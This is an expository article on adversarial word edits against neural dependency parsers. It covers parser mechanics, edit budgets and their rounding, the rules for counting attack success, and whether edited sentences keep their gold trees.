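# Adversarial word edits against syntactic parsers under small edit budgets

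## Parsers, trees and adversarial sentences

A syntactic parser takes a sentence and returns its grammatical structure as a tree. For "Casey hugged Kim", the tree records that "hugged" is the main verb, "Casey" its subject and "Kim" its object. Since the middle of the 2010s, neural parsers have attached about 95% of words correctly on English newspaper text, but their mistakes can look odd to a human reader. Replacing one noun with another may change the tree in several places, even when the grammar of the sentence stays the same. Researchers who study adversarial word edits search for such swaps, usually with a limit on how many words may change, to learn how much a parser's accuracy depends on the particular words in a sentence. When Zheng, Zeng and colleagues (2020) attacked a parser this way in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Neural Network-based Dependency Parsing Models*,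 they knew of no earlier adversarial examples for any syntactic task.

### Dependency trees and treebanks

In a dependency tree, every word attaches to exactly one head, which is either another word or an artificial root outside the sentence. The attached word is called the dependent, and the link between it and its head is called an arc. Arcs usually carry a label such as subject, object or determiner. A word may have any number of dependents, but because it has only one head, a sentence of n words has exactly n arcs. Following heads upwards from any word must lead to the root, so the arcs cannot form a cycle.

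A constituency tree represents the same sentence by grouping words into phrases. Each node above the words covers a span of them and has a phrase type. In "The link between the futures and stock markets ripped apart", one node marks the first eight words as a noun phrase. A dependency tree has no phrase nodes, so a phrase in it is a word together with all the words that depend on it, directly or indirectly.

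Parsers learn from treebanks, which are collections of sentences with trees that human annotators regard as correct (gold trees). Nearly all the attack experiments use the Penn Treebank (PTB), which consists of English news. Its original annotation is in phrases, so researchers use a program to convert it to dependency trees, and the trees depend on the program's settings. Zheng and colleagues kept a linking verb such as "is" as the head of its clause. In *A Closer Look into the Robustness of Neural Dependency Parsers*, Wang, Che and colleagues (2021) say it is more typical to attach the linking verb to the noun or adjective that follows it, and they ran experiments under both settings. A gold tree is thus correct relative to a convention, and results from two papers that use the PTB may be based on slightly different trees.

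Universal Dependencies (UD) is the main treebank collection for other languages. In *Universal Dependencies v2*, Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues (2020) describe it as an open community effort to annotate many languages consistently, with word segmentation, base forms, part-of-speech (POS) tags, morphological features and syntactic relations. It covered 90 languages at the time and had grown to 319 treebanks in 179 languages by 2026, according to *Meet UD_Czech-PDTC* (2026). Some uses of UD involve no parser. For example, *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), a grammar test for language models, draws directly on the UD annotation.

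Two scores measure how closely a parser's tree matches the gold tree. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words given the right head. The labelled attachment score (LAS) is the share given both the right head and the right label, so it cannot exceed the UAS. Scores on the PTB conventionally exclude punctuation.

### How a parser finds a tree

Parsing is a form of structured prediction, in which a model predicts many outputs that constrain one another. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020) classify both parsing and POS tagging this way in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models*. The constraint is strict in a tree, because changing one word's head may create a cycle and force another word to change its head too.

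Graph-based parsers deal with this by giving every possible tree y of a sentence x a score, and returning the tree that scores highest. The usual score is arc-factored, that is, a sum over the arcs in the tree:

s(x, y) = Σ s(h, m), over all arcs in y from a head h to a dependent m.

Scoring a tree as the sum of its arc scores makes it practical to find the best one. If exactly one word attaches to the root, a sentence of n words has nⁿ⁻¹ possible trees, which is a billion for ten words. But each of the ten words has only ten possible heads (the nine other words and the root), so a hundred arc scores determine the scores of all billion trees. A standard maximum spanning tree algorithm can then find the best tree without listing them all.

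A made-up example shows why the search is needed. Suppose that in "Casey hugged Kim" the arc from "hugged" to "Casey" scores 9, the arc from "hugged" to "Kim" scores 8, the arc from "Kim" to "hugged" scores 7, the arc from the root to "hugged" scores 6, and the arc from the root to "Kim" scores 2. If each word simply took its best head, "hugged" and "Kim" would attach to each other, and no word would attach to the root. Among the proper trees, the one with "hugged" at the top scores 6 + 9 + 8 = 23, and the one with "Kim" at the top scores 2 + 7 + 9 = 18. The parser returns the tree that scores 23, even though "Kim" scores higher than the root as the head of "hugged".

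The parser that researchers have attacked most is of this type. Dozat and Manning (2016), in *Deep Biaffine Attention for Neural Dependency Parsing*, feed the words and their POS tags to a recurrent neural network that runs over the sentence in both directions and gives each word a vector reflecting its context. Small additional networks turn that vector into two shorter ones, d for the word's role as a dependent and h for its role as a head. The score for attaching word i to word j is

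s(j, i) = hⱼᵀ U dᵢ + hⱼᵀ u,

where the matrix U and the vector u hold learned numbers. The first term measures how well this particular pair fits. The second measures how likely word j is to have dependents at all, which is high for verbs and low for articles. A similar classifier then picks the label for each arc. This deep biaffine parser reached 95.7% UAS and 94.1% LAS on the PTB, or about one wrong head in every 23 words.

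The score s(j, i) depends on the whole sentence, although the notation shows only two positions, because the network that produces the two vectors reads every word. An attacker who puts a new word in position seven therefore also changes the vectors of the other nine words, and all the arc scores change by a little or a lot.

Transition-based parsers build a tree through a series of small decisions rather than scoring the whole tree at once. *Stack-Pointer Networks for Dependency Parsing* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the stack-pointer parser, which first encodes the full sentence and then builds the tree from the root downwards. It keeps a stack of words whose dependents it is still looking for. At each step it points to a word, attaches it as a dependent of the word on top of the stack, and adds it to the stack. When the top word has no dependents left to find, the parser points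 to that word and removes it. For "Casey hugged Kim" it would attach "hugged" to the root, attach "Casey" to "hugged", remove "Casey", attach "Kim" to "hugged", and then clear the stack. The parser also keeps a list of available words so that no word gets a second head.

Each of these steps depends on the ones before it, so an early error can carry forward. Ma and colleagues say this error propagation is the known weakness of older transition-based parsers, which saw only local information, so they gave their stack-pointer parser a view of the whole sentence. It got more sentences entirely right than their re-implementation of the biaffine parser in English, Chinese and German, but was slightly worse at finding the top word of the sentence. Wang and colleagues attacked both parsers. Han and colleagues attacked the biaffine parser and used the stack-pointer parser as one of two reference parsers,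 whose trees stood in for the unknown gold tree of an edited sentence.

### What makes a sentence adversarial

An adversarial example is an input that someone has crafted to make a model fail. Zheng and colleagues write the condition for a parser f, a sentence x with gold tree y, and an edited sentence x′ as

f(x′) ≠ y and c(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The function c measures how far the edited sentence departs from the original, and ε is the maximum departure allowed. In a white-box attack, the attacker can use the parser's parameters and gradients to calculate which words the parser's scores depend on most. A black-box attacker sees only the trees the parser outputs, and has to work by trial and error or train a separate model to write the edits.

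The definition comes from work on classifiers and is harder to apply to trees. A sentiment classifier gives one answer per text, so an attack either flips it or fails. A parser gives a head and a label for every word, so an attack can change anything from one arc to the whole parse, and researchers have to decide how much damage counts as success. The errors may also appear far from the edit. In one long PTB sentence about stock-index arbitrage, Zheng and colleagues changed only the opening phrase, which made the biaffine parser misattach the word "difference" at the end.

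The larger difficulty is the y in the formula. It is the gold tree of the original sentence, and the condition makes sense only if it is also the gold tree of the edited one. For classifiers this is mostly harmless, since a film review with one word changed usually remains a positive or a negative review. Syntax is touchier. Han and colleagues give the example of "I am a writer" turning into "I fire a writer". If linking verbs hang from the noun, "writer" is the top word of the first sentence and "fire" the top word of the second, so a parser that returns a new tree has done its job. (Under the setting that Zheng and colleagues chose, the verb is on top in both sentences and only a label differs, which shows how much can turn on the convention.)

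According to Wang and colleagues, an attack on a parser must preserve the sentence's syntactic structure and fluency, whereas an attack on a sentiment classifier must preserve its meaning. Replacing "dog" with "cat" is therefore allowed against a parser, although it changes what the sentence is about. It is harder to determine whether a given edit leaves the syntactic structure unchanged, and many of the reported success rates depend on the answer.

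### The "stock" and "exchange" example

Zheng and colleagues open their paper with a sentence from the PTB, "The link between the futures and stock markets ripped apart." When they replace "stock" with "exchange", another singular noun, the biaffine parser makes four mistakes. They draw the two trees but don't list the arcs, so the heads below are read from the drawing.

| Word | Head in the original | Head after the edit |
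|---|---|---|
| The | link | link |
| link | ripped | ripped |
| between | link | link |
| the | futures | **markets** |
| futures | between | **markets** |
| and | futures | futures |
| stock / exchange | markets | **futures** |
| markets | futures | **between** |
| ripped | root | root |
| apart | ripped | ripped |
| . | ripped | ripped |

With the first tree as the gold tree, the parser attaches all 10 words of the original sentence correctly, a UAS of 100% with the full stop left out. After the edit, which changes one word, it attaches 6 of the 10 correctly, or 60%. If the full stop counts as a word, the scores are 11 out of 11 (100%) before the edit and 7 out of 11 (63.6%) after it. The six correctly attached words also keep their labels, so the LAS without punctuation is 60% too.

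All four errors come from one misjudged "and". In the original tree, the link is between the futures on one side and the stock markets on the other. In the new tree, "futures" and "exchange" together modify "markets", so the link is between two kinds of markets. Once the parser joins "futures" to "exchange", the other three arcs have to change too. The mistake therefore counts as four errors when scoring by arc, but only one when scoring by sentence.

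When Zheng and colleagues decide whether an attack has succeeded, they ignore arcs directly connected to the word they changed. This excludes the arc between "futures" and "exchange" and leaves three new errors, still enough for success. The second tree may not be wrong, however. "Futures and exchange markets" is a grammatical English phrase with "markets" as its head, and an annotator who saw only the edited sentence could plausibly choose that reading. The count of four errors depends on the assumption that the original structure still applies after the edit.

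### Where parser output goes now

Older surveys of parsing list translation, information extraction and sentiment analysis among its applications. Recent work offers narrower uses, in which the researcher wants the trees themselves.

Corpus linguists use parsers to study how sentence structure changes over time. In *Syntactic Language Change in English and German*, Chen, Breitbarth and colleagues (2024) ran five dependency parsers over parliamentary debates from about 160 years. The trends they found depended partly on the parser, and they warn against relying on a single one. A common measure in this field is dependency distance, the number of positions between a word and its head, which linguists treat as a sign of how hard a sentence is to process. The "stock" sentence shows how a parser error can distort this measure. Changing one noun, with no change in sentence length, raises the average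 dependency distance from 2.0 to 2.8, leaving out the root arc and the full stop. Even without an attacker, a parser that reacts this strongly to vocabulary could register a change in what politicians talk about as a change in their grammar.

Parsers also supply syntax to language models. Gao, Wang and Ding (2026), in *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs*, first parse the text into constituency trees, then pass these to a large language model through an added branch, with a learned gate that controls how much of the tree information gets through. On BLiMP, a test in which the model must prefer a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, accuracy rose from 78.58% to 83.12% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 79.95% to 84.61% for Llama-3-8B. A wrong tree would enter through the same branch, and although the gate might weaken its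 effect, the model would still be using an incorrect parse.

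## Edit budgets and measures of success

Under the condition c(x, x′) ≤ ε, researchers must still decide how to count edits and how much damage to a tree makes an attack successful. They have made both decisions in several ways, and the choice can change a reported success rate as much as switching to a different parser does.

### Counting edits

When an attack only replaces words, the edited sentence is as long as the original, and the simplest measure is the Hamming distance, the number of positions where their words differ. The "stock" and "exchange" sentences are at Hamming distance 1. La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, used this measure to test how steadily language models represent syntax when a few words change.

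Hamming distance is defined only for sentences of equal length, so an attack that deletes or inserts a word needs a more general measure, edit distance. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant et al., 2023) defines this as dist_O(x, x′), the smallest number of operations from a set O that turns x into x′. The operations can be deleting, inserting or substituting a single element. This gives the Levenshtein distance if O contains all three and the Hamming distance if it contains only substitution.

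Hamming and Levenshtein distances can differ even when the sentences have the same length. "Yesterday Casey hugged Kim" and "Casey hugged Kim yesterday" differ at all four positions, so their Hamming distance is 4. Their Levenshtein distance is 2, because it takes one deletion at the front and one insertion at the end. Both sentences have the same arcs, but their Hamming distance is as large as if every word had been replaced.

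A limit of two edits covers more sentences under Levenshtein distance, which allows insertions, deletions and substitutions, than under a measure that allows only substitutions. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of proving that no small edit can change a text classifier's answer, one for substitutions only and one for all three operations. On a set of news articles, the median proof reached two edits with both methods. The paper does not regard the two distances as comparable, so it counts the texts inside each limit instead. By that count, the Levenshtein proof covered at least 2.5 times as many texts. The paper also notes that a single inserted word is enough to void a guarantee that covers only substitutions.

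The edit budget also depends on what counts as a word. The PTB treats punctuation marks and the parts of contractions as separate words, so "But fund managers say they're ready." has eight words in the treebank but six when split at spaces. An attacker who may change 15% of the words gets 1.2 edits by the first count and 0.9 by the second.

### A number of words or a share of the sentence

Some studies fix the number of edits. La Malfa and colleagues allowed edits to one, two or three words per sentence on English UD treebanks. Most attacks on parsers instead limit edits to a share of the words in the sentence. Zheng and colleagues set this share at 5%, 10% or 15%, and Wang and colleagues used 15%. A fixed number changes a larger share of a short sentence, since three words are 30% of a 10-word sentence but only 7.5% of a 40-word one. A budget of 15% allows six edits in the 40-word sentence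 and one or two in the 10-word one.

The share may also be calculated from only some of the words. *Another Dead End for Morphological Tags?* (2023), a study of parsers on 14 UD treebanks, uses the share of content words, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The "stock" sentence has 11 words with the full stop, 10 without it, and 6 content words (link, futures, stock, markets, ripped, apart), so a 15% budget is 1.65, 1.5 or 0.9 words respectively.

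None of these is a whole number, and how a program rounds them matters most for short sentences and small budgets. For a 12-word sentence with γ = 5%, γn is 0.6, so rounding down allows no edits. Wang and colleagues' algorithm replaces a word, adds one to a counter t, and stops if t ≥ γn. Because the check comes after the replacement, the sentence gets one edit, or 8.3% of its words, so the algorithm in effect rounds up. In their prose description, the process stops once the share of changed words exceeds γ, which allows one more edit than the algorithm when γn is a whole number.

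| Words in the sentence | γn at 5% | Rounding down | Stop when t ≥ γn | Stop when t > γn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Zheng and colleagues give no rounding rule. Their black-box algorithm takes the "top-κ positions", which has no clear meaning when κ is 0.6. Their white-box algorithm stops when the number of words to replace is greater than κ. The 12-word sentence gets no edit if that number includes the word just selected, and one edit if it includes only words already replaced.

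When a 5% edit budget is rounded down to a whole number of words, the attacker cannot edit any sentence shorter than 20 words. If 40% of a test set were that short and stayed in the denominator, the success rate could not exceed 60%, however fragile the parser. A different rounding rule may therefore change the measured robustness of the same parser.

### How many edited sentences there are

A small budget still leaves a very large number of possible edits. Suppose a 20-word sentence has 12 replaceable words, each with 50 candidates, and the attacker may change at most three. The number of edited sentences with exactly k changes is the number of ways to choose k positions, times 50 for each position:

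- one change: 12 × 50 = 600
- two changes: 66 × 50² = 165,000
- three changes: 220 × 50³ = 27,500,000

Suppose an attacker can replace up to three words in a 20-word sentence, where 12 of the words are replaceable and each has 50 possible substitutes. This allows 27,665,600 altered sentences, more than 99% of which have three changes. A parser that handles 1,000 sentences a second would need almost eight hours to parse them all. If the attacker could also delete any of the 20 words or insert one of 50 words in any of the 21 gaps, the number of possible single edits would rise from 600 to 1,670.

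Attackers therefore search only a tiny part of this space. On the same sentence, the black-box algorithm of Zheng and colleagues would run the parser 12 times to rank the positions and at most 150 times to try candidates at the top three. When such a search fails, a successful edit may still exist among the millions of untried ones, so the search's success rate is a lower bound on the share of sentences that have a successful edit within the budget.

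The number of candidates per word matters more than the number of words. Wang and colleagues generated candidates in four ways, then filtered them for grammar and fluency, which left an average of about three per word. With three candidates instead of 50, the total for the 20-word sentence falls to 36 + 594 + 5,940 = 6,570, which the same parser could check in seven seconds. Wang and colleagues still searched greedily. With filters this strict, an exhaustive search of up to three edits looks feasible for many sentences, and it would replace the lower limit from greedy search with an exact answer.

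### Measuring the damage

The most direct measure is the fall in UAS or LAS over the whole test set. It is calculated over arcs, so it reflects how many errors an edit causes. The attack success rate is the share of attacked sentences on which the attack worked under some stated rule. Suppose a parser gets every arc right in 100 sentences of 20 words. One attack causes a single error in every sentence, and another causes ten errors in each of ten sentences. Both attacks cause errors in 100 of the 2,000 arcs, so UAS falls by 5 points. If one error is enough to count as success, the success rate is 100% for the first attack and 10% for the second.

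Real results show a milder version of this. Wang and colleagues attacked the biaffine and stack-pointer parsers, both using the same type of word vectors. LAS fell by 8.40 points for the biaffine parser and 8.41 for the stack-pointer parser, with success rates of 55.3% and 52.6%. The two parsers look equally fragile by LAS, but the biaffine parser looks a little worse by success rate.

A success rate also depends on which sentences are counted. In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues changed up to three words in one phrase and counted only errors inside a separate phrase. Only 1,420 of the 2,416 PTB test sentences had a suitable pair of phrases, and the white-box success rate of 40% refers to those. As a share of the full test set, it would be about 24%. Either figure is legitimate if readers are told which sentences it covers.

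The average number of words changed shows how much of the budget an attack used, but it also depends on which sentences are included and how failed attempts are counted. At a 5% budget, the white-box attack on the parser without POS tags changed 0.60 words per sentence and succeeded on 55% of sentences. If that average covers all sentences, at least 40% of them had no changed word, and nearly every sentence with a change counted as a success. The black-box attack changed 0.99 words per sentence and succeeded on 42%, so its average almost certainly includes many failed edits. The white-box average seems to count failed attempts as zero changes. If so, the two averages measure different things, and the white-box attack made more edits than its average suggests.

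The smallest number of edits that succeeds on a given sentence is a more informative measure. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, define a classifier's robustness radius as the largest number r for which no permitted substitution of up to r words makes it give a wrong answer. The smallest successful edit therefore changes r + 1 words. An attack that succeeds with k changes proves that the radius is at most k − 1. Proving that the radius is at least r requires checking every permitted edit of up to r words or finding a mathematical shortcut.

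Yang and colleagues tested every edit of up to four words on 200 short film reviews, allowing only a few close synonyms for each word. A classifier built on the language model BERT withstood every one-word edit on 80% of the reviews, every two-word edit on 60%, every three-word edit on 43.5% and every four-word edit on 32.5%. These four rates are more useful than one success rate at a single budget because they show how quickly robustness falls as the budget grows. The average share of words an attack changes is a poor substitute, since it depends on how well the attack searches. On longer reviews, for example, Yang and colleagues' algorithm changed 2.87% of the words on average against the same type of classifier, while an older algorithm changed 8.47%.

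Each arc in a dependency tree has its own radius, so an evaluation must also choose whether to report radii for individual arcs or for the whole tree. The tree's radius is the smallest of its arcs' radii, because changing any arc changes the tree. A parse could have many arcs that survive five edits and still have a tree radius of zero because the attachment of one prepositional phrase is uncertain.

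All of these measures concern the worst edit that an attacker can find. Yang and colleagues also estimated how harmful a typical edit is, by drawing 5,000 random edits per text from the permitted set. With that many samples, the estimated share of harmless edits has a 99.5% probability of being within 2.5 percentage points of the true share. An attack could fool the BERT classifier on 89.9% of the longer reviews. Yet on 90.66% of them, more than nine in ten random edits did no harm, even when up to a quarter of the words could change. Both results can hold because an attacker can try many edits and needs only one to succeed. If each of the 600 one-word edits in the earlier example had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 95% of the time.

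The right measure depends on the use. A linguist who parses old parliamentary debates faces no attacker and should care more about the typical edit than the worst one. La Malfa and colleagues used a measure between the typical and the worst case. They drew a number of random edits for each sentence, kept the one that reduced performance most, and averaged those drops over all sentences. The largest drop can grow but not shrink as more edits are drawn, so the result depends on the number of draws.

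### Three rules for counting a success

Zheng and colleagues count an attack as successful if it causes any new error outside the arcs directly connected to a changed word. This rule excludes more arcs for some words than for others. In the "stock" sentence, changing "ripped" excludes four of the 11 original arcs (its own and those of "link", "apart" and the full stop), while changing "stock" excludes only one. This makes it harder to succeed by changing a verb with many dependents. The exclusion is still reasonable, because the arcs next to an edit are the most likely to have new correct heads.

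Wang and colleagues compare the parser's accuracy on the sentence before and after the edit, and count any drop as a success. They give arcs next to the changed word the same weight as all others. An edit that causes new errors is not a success if it also fixes at least as many old ones.

Han and colleagues count an edited sentence as a sentence-level success if the victim parser's tree differs from a reference parser's tree or, in their strictest version, from a tree on which two reference parsers agree. Because this measure does not use the original tree, it works even when an edit adds or removes words and that tree no longer fits. However, it also counts errors unrelated to the edit, and unedited PTB sentences already score 40.7% under the strictest version.

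The table below applies the three rules to four made-up outcomes in which the reference parsers return the correct tree for the edited sentence.

| Outcome of the edit | New error away from the edit | Lower accuracy than before | Disagreement with reference parsers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old error disappears and a new one appears far from the edit | success | no success | success |
| The parser gives the changed word a wrong head and otherwise returns the same arcs as before | no success | success | success |
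| The correct tree changes in several places and the parser returns the new tree | success | success | no success |
| The parser repeats an old error and changes nothing | no success | no success | success |

For any two of these rules, some outcomes count as a success only under the first and others only under the second. No rule is therefore uniformly stricter than another, and no conversion factor can turn a success rate under one rule into a rate under another.

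Differences in how success is counted affect one of the few direct comparisons in the field. At a 15% budget, Wang and colleagues report a success rate of 44% for their own attack and 51% for the black-box attack of Zheng and colleagues. They take the gap as a sign that some of the earlier successes came from invalid edits, which is plausible because human annotators also preferred the sentences their attack produced. But the 51% matches the figure that Zheng and colleagues published under their own rule, whereas the 44% counts any fall in UAS. This difference may account for part of the gap, though it is unclear whether it widens or narrows it. Testing more sentences wouldn't settle the question, because with 2,416 sentences the sampling error on such rates is only about two percentage points either way.

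The success rate also depends on whether label errors count. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues counted a fall in LAS as a success, and their rate against a biaffine parser was 55.3% instead of 44%. They had also switched to the more usual treatment of linking verbs, but UAS fell by almost the same amount in both experiments (6.50 and 6.67 points). Most of the extra 11 points therefore probably come from sentences in which only a label changed.

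Which edits are permitted can matter even more than the rule. With the budget at 15% and the rule unchanged, Wang and colleagues' attack had a success rate of 89% when a new word only had to have the same POS tag as the old one, and 44% when it had to pass all their filters.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss the same problem for attacks that try to make generative AI systems comply with harmful requests. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To compare two rates, the probabilities must be worth comparing, and each rate must validly measure its own probability. They liken a violation of the first condition to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Rates computed under different success rules also violate this condition, because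 they estimate the probabilities of different events.

Their second condition depends on the distinction between a success criterion and the method used to check it. For a parser, the criterion is whether the output differs from the correct tree of the edited sentence. All three rules check this imperfectly, because two rely on the original sentence's gold tree and the third relies on other parsers. A success rate can therefore be wrong even when it isn't being compared with another.

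### Longer sentences fail more often

Any rule that counts a sentence as a success after a single error makes long sentences look fragile. If each arc fails independently with probability p, a sentence of n words has at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 2%, the success rate is 18% for a 10-word sentence and 55% for a 40-word one, even though the parser's expected UAS is 98% on both.

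Parser errors are not independent, as the four linked errors in the "stock" sentence showed. At the same rate of wrong arcs, clustered errors affect fewer sentences, but longer sentences are still more likely to contain one. Suppose errors always came in groups of four, and each word had a 0.5% chance of setting off a group. About 2% of arcs would still be wrong, but only about 5% of 10-word sentences and 18% of 40-word sentences would contain an error.

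A budget that grows with sentence length makes longer sentences even easier to attack, because the attacker gets more edits as well as more positions to choose from and more arcs to break. Two treebanks with different average sentence lengths can therefore produce different success rates even if the parser is equally sensitive to word changes in both. The new-error and accuracy rules exclude errors that existed before the edit, but a longer sentence still has more places where a new error can occur.

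### What a study should report

Studies should report the budget as a whole number of edits per sentence, along with the rounding rule, the permitted operations, the definition of a word and the size of the candidate lists after filtering. A study that sets its budget as a share of the words in a sentence can easily add results for exactly one, two and three edits, which other researchers can compare with their own regardless of rounding.

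To measure the damage, I would give UAS and LAS before and after the attack priority over the success rate, and also report both scores without the arcs that touch a changed word. Any report of the success rate should include the rule for counting an attack as successful, the number of sentences in the denominator, and the number that the attacker could not edit at all. It should also break the rate down by sentence length, because a single average hides the effect described above.

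The results would be easier to interpret if papers also applied the same success rule to two baselines, unedited sentences (where that makes sense) and random edits from the same candidate lists. Random edits need to be repeated, and *Another Dead End for Morphological Tags?* does this well, with ten different edited test sets at each level. Publishing the edited sentences, with the parser's trees before and after, would help most. Readers could then apply all three success rules to the same attack, which they can't do with only a published percentage.

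## When an edited sentence keeps its correct tree

When a parser returns a different tree for an edited sentence, either the parser has made a mistake, or the edit has changed the sentence's structure and the parser has parsed the new structure correctly. Comparing the two trees can't show which happened. To prove that the parser made an error, someone must know the correct tree of the edited sentence, which no treebank contains because the attacker has just written the sentence.

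Most substitution studies assume that the original gold tree still applies after an edit. This allows Zheng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues to calculate UAS after an attack without new annotation. Han and colleagues reject the assumption, because even a small edit is likely to change a sentence's structure. Each side can point to edits that support it, so the disagreement depends on how often the assumption holds for the edits that attacks actually make.

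### Why a tree can survive a change of meaning

A dependency tree doesn't record what the words mean, so an edit can change a sentence's meaning without changing its correct tree. If "She wore a white dress" becomes "She wore a black dress", the adjective still modifies "dress" and every other arc stays the same. Zheng and colleagues give replacing "white" with "black" as an example of an acceptable edit. In their view, a robust parser should do equally well on sentences that have the same structure but different meanings.

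An edited sentence can keep its correct tree without making sense. La Malfa and colleagues generated a swap that turns "A windpipe cell already knows it's a windpipe cell" into "A trachea cubicle already knows it's a windpipe cubicle", which is nonsense with the same structure. Lewis Carroll's poem *Jabberwocky* replaces most of the content words with invented ones, but readers can still tell that in "the slithy toves did gyre" the toves are doing the gyring. Articles, auxiliaries and word endings show much of the structure. Attacks on parsers mostly leave such words alone. Zheng and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, forbid replacing pronouns, articles, conjunctions, numerals and punctuation, which makes it more plausible that the correct tree stays the same than it would be for arbitrary edits.

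### Why an equal POS tag does not guarantee an equal tree

Both groups also require the new word to have the same POS tag as the old one. This rules out many bad edits, such as replacing a verb with a noun. But a tag gives only a word's class and form, and words with the same tag can combine with other words in different ways.

The edit from "I am a writer" to "I fire a writer" passes this check because the PTB tags both "am" and "fire" as present-tense verbs outside the third person singular. If linking verbs attach to the noun, the edit changes the correct head of three of the four words, so a parser that returns the right tree for "I fire a writer" scores a UAS of 25% against the old tree. The check would reject the edit if it used UD's main tags, which mark "am" as an auxiliary and "fire" as a verb.

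Two ordinary verbs can also differ in the dependents they take. "They gave the boss a clown" and "They called the boss a clown" have identical tags. Under UD, "boss" changes from indirect object to object, and "clown" from object to a complement that describes the boss. The heads stay the same, so UAS is unaffected, but a correct parser loses two labels in LAS. Other swaps produce a pattern the new verb doesn't allow. Kasai and Frank, in *Jabberwocky Parsing* (2019), cite "it stays the shuttle", which gives an object to a verb that doesn't take one. An annotator might still call "shuttle" the object, since people can interpret familiar verbs in unfamiliar patterns, or might decide that the sentence has no correct tree.

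Kasai and Frank measured how much such clashes matter by either replacing content words with random words of the same tag or blanking them out, so that the parser had only their tags. On direct objects, the parser's F1 (a score that combines missed and false detections) was 80.3% with random words and 86.7% with blanks. On indirect objects, which are much rarer, it was 28.6% with random words and 62.5% with blanks. The parser thus did worse with a random verb than with a blank one, as one would expect if random verbs often suggested the wrong set of dependents.

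Replacing a noun can move an arc that doesn't touch the noun. Collins, in *A New Statistical Parser Based on Bigram Lexical Dependencies* (1996), listed prepositional phrase attachment among the decisions that require a parser to know the actual words. In "Casey ate pizza with cutlery", the phrase "with cutlery" attaches to "ate", but if "pineapple" replaces "cutlery", the phrase attaches to "pizza". The edit changes only one word, and both sentences are fluent and have the same tags.

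Zheng and colleagues' precaution of ignoring arcs connected to the changed word also fails in this case. It works for "I fire a writer", where every new arc touches the edited verb. In the pizza sentence, the PTB conversion attaches the preposition to "ate" or "pizza" and the noun to the preposition, so the arc that moves doesn't touch the edited noun. A parser that correctly moved the phrase would count as fooled. The precaution would work under UD, which attaches the preposition to its noun and the noun to "ate" or "pizza".

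Even stricter matching does not solve this problem. *A systematic comparison of methods for low-resource dependency parsing* (2019) describes a way to create extra training sentences by swapping words that have the same tag, morphological features and dependency label, and presents it as preserving the original tree. In one example, "He borrowed a book from the library" becomes "He wore a umbrella from the library". In the first sentence, "from the library" modifies "borrowed", but in the second it more naturally modifies "umbrella". A few wrong trees may do little harm in training data, but in an attack each one could be counted as a parser error.

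A parser trained on tags alone shows roughly how much structure the tags leave undetermined. Kasai and Frank trained the biaffine parser on correct POS tags without words, and it found 88.0% of heads in PTB development sentences, compared with 93.6% when it was given words as well. Some of the remaining decisions evidently depend on the specific words, and those are the decisions a substitution can change.

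### Four filters

Wang and colleagues tried to make the assumption safer with four filters. A candidate has to pass all of them.

The POS filter runs an automatic tagger and discards a candidate whose tag differs from the original word's. Wang and colleagues call it essential for preserving structure. It can miss the kinds of edit described above, and it depends on the tagger handling an unusual sentence correctly.

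The embedding filter compares word meanings using vectors that other researchers had adjusted so that a word's nearest neighbours are its synonyms. It calculates the cosine similarity between the original word's vector u and the candidate's vector v, u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), and discards candidates that score below 0.7. This should remove "fire" as a replacement for "am" and "pineapple" for "cutlery". It probably also removes "black" for "white", since these are opposites. It doesn't remove every structural change, because near-synonyms can take different dependents. "Casey gave Kim a book" is fine, but "Casey donated Kim a book" is doubtful. This filter is stricter than Wang and colleagues' definition of a valid attack requires, but they include it because non-synonyms often make a sentence less fluent.

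The third filter is an off-the-shelf grammar checker, which discards candidates that introduce errors. It can catch mistakes such as "a umbrella", but not edits that turn one grammatical structure into another, as in "I fire a writer".

The last filter uses the perplexity of the sentence under the language model GPT-2. If p is the probability that the model gives each word after reading the words before it, the perplexity of a sentence with n words is

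PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

The filter discards a candidate if it raises the sentence's perplexity by more than 20. Because the formula averages over words, the same edit raises perplexity more in a short sentence, so the filter is stricter on short sentences. Suppose a sentence has a perplexity of 100 and the new word is 100 times less probable than the old one, with the other probabilities unchanged. In a 10-word sentence, perplexity rises to about 158 and the filter discards the edit, while in a 40-word sentence it rises to about 112 and the edit passes.

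The filters also check each replacement separately against the original sentence. An attack that changes six words may combine six edits that each pass, and no filter checks the sentence with all six changes.

### What the filters remove

Wang and colleagues added the filters one at a time and repeated the attack on the biaffine parser with a budget of 15%. The parser's UAS was 95.45% before any edits, and the average perplexity of the test set was 127.67.

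| Filters in use | UAS after the attack | Success rate | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| POS | 72.21 | 89% | 326.06 |
| POS, embedding | 79.87 | 75% | 286.92 |
| POS, embedding, grammar | 81.52 | 71% | 254.95 |
| All four | 88.95 | 44% | 139.99 |

The attack lowers UAS by about 23 points with only the POS filter, and by 6.5 with all four filters. The perplexity filter cuts the success rate most, by 27 points, compared with 14 for the embedding filter and 4 for the grammar checker. But these contributions depend on the order in which the filters were applied. A candidate that both the embedding and perplexity filters would reject counts only towards the embedding filter, which came earlier, so the perplexity filter's share would probably have been larger if it had come second.

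Some of the edits discarded in the fall from 89% to 44% changed the correct tree, and others were odd but left it intact. Wang and colleagues asked human annotators to check only the sentences that had passed all four filters, so we don't know how many of the lost successes were invalid.

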